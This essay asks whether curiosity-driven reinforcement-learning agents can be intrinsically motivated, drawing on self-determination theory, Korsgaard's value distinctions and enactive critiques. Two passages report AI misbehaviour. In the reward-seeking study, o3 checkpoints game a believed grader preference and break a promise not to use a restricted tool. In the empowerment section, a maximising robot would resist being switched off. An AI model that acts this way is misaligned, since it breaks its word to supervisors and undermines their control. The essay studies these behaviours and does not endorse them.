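If an agent explores to maximise a reward, its exploration is extrinsically motivated by Ryan and Deci's definition. The argument doesn't depend on how the reward is calculated, so it would apply equally to rewards for novelty, learning progress and empowerment.

### Is reward what the agent is after?

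The first premise is true in one sense, since learning changes the agent's policy in ways that tend to increase its reward. But that describes the learning process, and the agent's choices may not involve reward at all. Take a very simple agent with two actions, looking around and staying put. It stores a number for each action, called a preference, and the gap between the two numbers sets how often it takes each action. When action *a* earns reward *r*, a common learning rule changes the preference *h* for each action *b*:

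$$h(b) \leftarrow h(b) + \alpha\, r\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{b=a} - \pi(b)\big)$$

Here α is again the learning rate, π(*b*) is the current probability of action *b*, and the term before it is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the other. Suppose the two preferences start equal and α is 1. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for looking around, the probability that it looks around again rises from 50% to 73%, and a second such reward raises it to 82%. The agent keeps no record of past rewards and doesn't predict future ones, so it can't be aiming at them.

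An agent can reliably earn high reward without representing reward, a point that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) credit to Alex Turner in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. In one well-known case, an agent got reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. It learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there.

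The first premise is more plausible for agents that plan, like the forgetful bird that hunted for worms. A planner uses predicted reward to decide, so if an engineer changes the prediction, the planner's choice can change without further training.

A language model, however, has learned about rewards and graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may reason about what its grader rewards. If it does so and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

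To measure this more systematically, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other set, the two preferences are reversed. The researchers didn't just state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might suspect a test. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they define the *grader gap* as the difference between how often the two copies show the behaviour:

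$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, leadership for})$$

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. The gap was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for an early version (40% and 24%). In tests of coding style, the average gap also tended to grow during training, while the models' preferences between other authorities changed much less.

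So the first premise may become more accurate as training goes on, at least for models like these. But Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that pursues approval as an end in itself from one that pursues it to avoid being modified. If approval is the end, the model does pursue something for its own sake, and the task is a means to it. These models were also rewarded for completing tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents trained to be curious.

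Even when the first premise is false of an agent, the agent may not be exploring for the sake of exploring. The agent with two preferences doesn't look around for the sake of reward, but it doesn't seem to do so for the sake of anything else either. Barto cites McFarland and Bösser's view that it makes sense to talk about motives only if an agent weighs alternatives when it decides, which excludes a clockwork toy however many internal states it has. This is a problem for defenders of curious machines, because the agents of which the first premise is most clearly false may be too simple to have aims.

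### Can the reward come apart from the activity?

For agents that do plan, the argument depends on the second premise, in which "reward" can mean two things. Barto, following the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, distinguishes rewards, which are the objects or events that make an animal come back for more, from the reward signals that its brain produces. For a curious animal, the reward might be a new place to explore, and the signal is activity in certain neurons.

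The reward signal can occur without exploration. Animals that are neither hungry nor thirsty will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. But if the possibility of getting the signal without the activity made a motive extrinsic, a person's love of puzzles would be extrinsic too, because someone could in principle stimulate her brain in the same way. Whether the agent would choose the signal over the activity seems more relevant.

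Suppose two robots plan by imagining possible futures and scoring each one. One scores a future by how much it expects to learn, and the other by the number it expects to find in its reward register, the part of its memory that receives the reward signal. Normally, the register records how much the robot has learned, in bits. Then an engineer adds a button that writes a 5 to the register, and both robots can already predict its effect.

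| What the robot scores | Explore an unfamiliar room | Press the button | Read a plan of the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected learning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected number in the register | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Both robots maximise a score, and they would have behaved identically before the button existed. The objection applies only to the robot that presses the button, because the other robot is trying to learn, and learning is part of exploring rather than something it gets in return.

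However, the last column shows a limit to this reply. The robot that seeks to learn would read a plan of the room as readily as explore it, if the plan contained the same information. A caver who loves exploring might refuse a map because it would spoil the trip. So exploring is something the robot does for its own sake if the word means finding things out, but going to look is a means to that end.

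Self-determination theory faces a similar problem. Deci and Ryan wrote in 1985 that, for intrinsically motivated behaviour, the "primary rewards are the experiences of effectance and autonomy" (quoted by Deterding and colleagues). The same book says the main motivators are "the spontaneous, internal experiences that accompany the behavior" (quoted by Barto). The same argument can be made with "experience of effectance" in place of "reward". A child does a puzzle to have an experience, the experience is separable from the puzzle, and so her motivation is extrinsic.

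To avoid this, Deci and Ryan need enjoyment to be part of the activity rather than a result of it. That is plausible for the puzzle, because the child's enjoyment consists partly in noticing that a piece might fit, whereas a sweet given after each piece would be separate from doing the puzzle. But "accompany" is too weak a word for this, since music accompanies a film and people can play either without the other. If Deci and Ryan do say that enjoyment is part of the activity, someone defending machines can say the same about learning and exploring.

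### What makes something an end?

The separable-reward argument seems to repeat a mistake that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard identified in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983). She argued that philosophers often confuse where a thing's value comes from with how people value it. A thing is *intrinsically* good if it has its value in itself, and *extrinsically* good if it gets its value from another source. Whether people value it as an end or as a means is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) still gives "in itself" and "for its own sake" as two names for the same kind of value.

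For Kant, happiness is an end whose value depends on something else. People always value it for its own sake, but it is good only when accompanied by a good will (Langton, 2007, *Objective and Unconditioned Value*).

Korsgaard argues that people who confuse the two questions treat anything that is good because it is pleasant as a mere means to pleasure. Suppose a man sings in a choir because he enjoys it, and would leave if he stopped enjoying it. His enjoyment explains why singing is worthwhile for him, but his aim when he turns up may still be to sing rather than to get the enjoyment. Similarly, exploring may matter to an agent only because its reward function rewards exploring. The reward function explains where the value comes from, but whether the agent treats exploring as a means depends on how it chooses, as with the two robots.

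In his 2007 blog discussion *Distinguished Distinctions*, the philosopher Michael Pakaluk questions whether these are two distinctions in the same thing, because one concerns what has value and the other concerns people's attitudes. This difference is useful for the separable-reward argument because an engineer can find out where a reward comes from by reading the program, but may have to test the agent to discover what it treats as an end.

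Langton thinks Korsgaard's scheme leaves out a way of valuing things. For example, a man called Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He doesn't value the ring for itself, or as a means, since he isn't using it to achieve anything. Standard reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because the ring is neither a primary nor a secondary reward. A programmer could make the reward for keeping the ring depend on the marriage, but this would represent when Rudolph cares about the ring rather than why.

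Langton also points out that people can value something as an end even when it is useful only as a means. A miser does this with money. An agent might likewise treat novelty as an end even though its designer wanted it only as a means.

### Whose purpose does the exploring serve?

Engineers usually add a novelty bonus for a practical reason, such as helping an agent reach the exit of a maze. The agent need not be exploring for the sake of the exit just because the engineer had that purpose. Human curiosity presumably also evolved because of its effects, so if a useful origin made a motive extrinsic, human curiosity would be extrinsic too.

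The same can happen when the outside purpose belongs to a person. Barto quotes Vannevar Bush, who wrote in a 1945 report to the US president that basic research is "performed without thought of practical ends" but provides the knowledge that practical applications depend on. A government may fund a scientist for the sake of those applications even if she has no interest in them.

Unlike evolution, which has no intentions, the designer wanted the agent to explore for a purpose, but that difference alone doesn't seem to matter. Parents may read to their daughter every night so that she will do well at school, and she may still grow up to love books for their own sake.

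The designer's control over the reward matters more than the reward's origin. She can reduce the bonus halfway through training or replace it, and the agent's behaviour will change accordingly, whereas evolution can't change the curiosity of someone who is already alive. But this objection applies only to what the designer does later, so it no longer holds once she releases an agent with a fixed reward function and leaves it alone.

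An animal can benefit from its own curiosity, and this is the hardest difference to dismiss. Evolution doesn't always favour what is good for the individual, since a trait can spread by helping offspring at a parent's expense, but things can still go well or badly for the parent. It's much less clear that anything can go well or badly for a program in a maze. Korsgaard (2025) argues in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* that all judgements of goodness depend on the idea of something being good *for* someone. If that is right, a reward function can make an agent explore without making exploring good for it.

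### Does anything matter to the agent?

Supporters of *enactive* cognitive science, which holds that living things give their surroundings meaning by acting in them, turn this worry into a general criticism of artificial agents. The main statement of this criticism is a 2009 paper by Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke. *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (Guckelsberger and Salge, 2016) summarises Froese and Ziemke's argument. A robot needs some measure of whether its actions are good or bad, but if a designer supplies that measure, good and bad have meaning only for the designer.

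Froese and Ziemke draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that a machine can go on existing without doing anything, but an organism has to keep acting or it will die. Food matters to a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without it, whereas a maze program that receives zero reward for a million steps is no worse off than when it started. Froese and Ziemke therefore require an agent to produce and maintain its own identity, and to adjust its behaviour according to how close it is to breaking down.

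Guckelsberger and Salge argue that an agent could meet both requirements by maximising empowerment, its potential influence over what it will observe:

1. An organism or machine whose survival is uncertain must be able to affect and sense its surroundings in order to get energy and materials.
2. Empowerment measures this ability, and falls to zero when the agent has no influence that it can perceive.
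3. At zero, the agent can't recover without outside help, so zero marks the limit of its viability.
4. By keeping its empowerment above zero, the agent preserves its ability to go on doing so, much as an organism maintains the processes that keep it alive.
5. Different levels above zero tell the agent which situations are riskier. On a windy bridge, for example, the edge is worse than the middle, even before anything has happened to the agent.

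They say that empowerment captures this better than a battery reading, because a robot that has been switched off can still have a full battery, but its empowerment is zero. They add that a robot maintaining its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment survived when energy was scarce, although they had no information about which states counted as death.

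The third step is the weakest, because zero empowerment seems to be a sign of danger rather than a definition of death. An agent locked in a single grid square has no empowerment over its position, but it could be in perfect condition. A patient under a general anaesthetic can't influence anything for an hour, then wakes up. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that switching off an ordinary robot does little harm in the short term, because most robots don't have to keep repairing themselves.

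Guckelsberger and Salge also acknowledge that empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious, so the danger has to come from its body or surroundings. The measure also doesn't emerge from the agent's own activity, at least when a designer writes it into the program, and calculating it requires someone to have already decided where the agent ends and the world begins. They conclude that if Froese and Ziemke are right about what concern requires, empowerment in an agent that really could perish would amount to genuine concern.

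Suppose two identical robots maximise empowerment, and neither knows that an engineer keeps a backup of one of them. If both fell off a bridge, only the one without a backup would be lost for good. On the enactive view, that robot may have more at stake, although both avoid the edge for the same reasons. A defender of the view could reply that having something at stake depends on having to maintain oneself from moment to moment, and that a backup doesn't remove that need. But most current robots wouldn't meet that condition even without a backup.

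Later enactive work relies less on the threat of death. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) say in *The Problem of Meaning* that it has been hard to build agents that are sensitive to what is relevant in a particular context. They focus on a proposal to design agents with stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting, which could provide a basis for values. Such a pattern can be compared to a habit, which keeps itself going through repetition without the person's life depending on it.

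Even if the enactive critics are right, having something at stake is at most a precondition for intrinsic motivation. An animal that explores to avoid starving is exploring for food, which is an outcome separable from the exploration. White thought effectance was most active between such emergencies. So an agent could have motives of its own, in the enactive sense, and still never do an activity for the sake of the activity itself.

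### Does enjoyment have to be felt?

Self-determination theory defines its main ideas in terms of experience. Deterding and colleagues quote Ryan and Deci's 2002 definition of competence as a felt sense of confidence and of having an effect, "not an attained skill or capability". By this definition, a violinist who plays superbly but feels hopeless about her playing isn't satisfying her need for competence.

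Reinforcement learning has no corresponding requirement. Barto notes that its standard account doesn't mention feelings of pleasantness or unpleasantness. *Hedonic* theories of motivation, by contrast, use such feelings to explain, for instance, why animals that aren't hungry still prefer some foods to others. Barto accepts that leaving feelings out may exclude something important, but says a theory based on optimisation doesn't need them.

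If intrinsic motivation requires felt enjoyment, no reward formula is sufficient for it. An agent might explore constantly, ignore the button in the engineer's test and have a lot at stake, but it would be intrinsically motivated only if it also felt enjoyment. Nobody can establish that by reading its reward function. Behaviour is also weaker evidence of enjoyment in a program than in a monkey, because a monkey's brain resembles ours and nobody designed the monkey to look curious.

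The separable-reward argument concludes that the agent's exploring is extrinsically motivated, but that doesn't follow from the agent feeling nothing. Such an agent would feel neither interest in a puzzle nor pressure to finish it, so Ryan and Deci's distinction might not apply to it. If the agent did have experiences, the argument would still need an answer, because the agent might be exploring only as a means to a pleasant feeling.

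On a functional account, enjoyment is whatever has a particular role in producing behaviour, so a machine could count as enjoying something while the question of machine consciousness remains open. The account would have to specify that role. Psychologists' descriptions of people suggest that enjoyment keeps someone at an activity when nothing else depends on it, and that it responds to how the activity is going. Someone who enjoys an activity for its own sake would turn down the reward signal if it were offered without the activity. Their enjoyment also tends to weaken when somebody else takes control.

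The robot that scores futures by expected learning does fairly well on the first three. It explores without an external reward, stops exploring a room once it has nothing more to learn there, and ignores the button. It fails on the fourth because it would explore just as readily if someone started ordering it from room to room, as long as it expected to learn as much.
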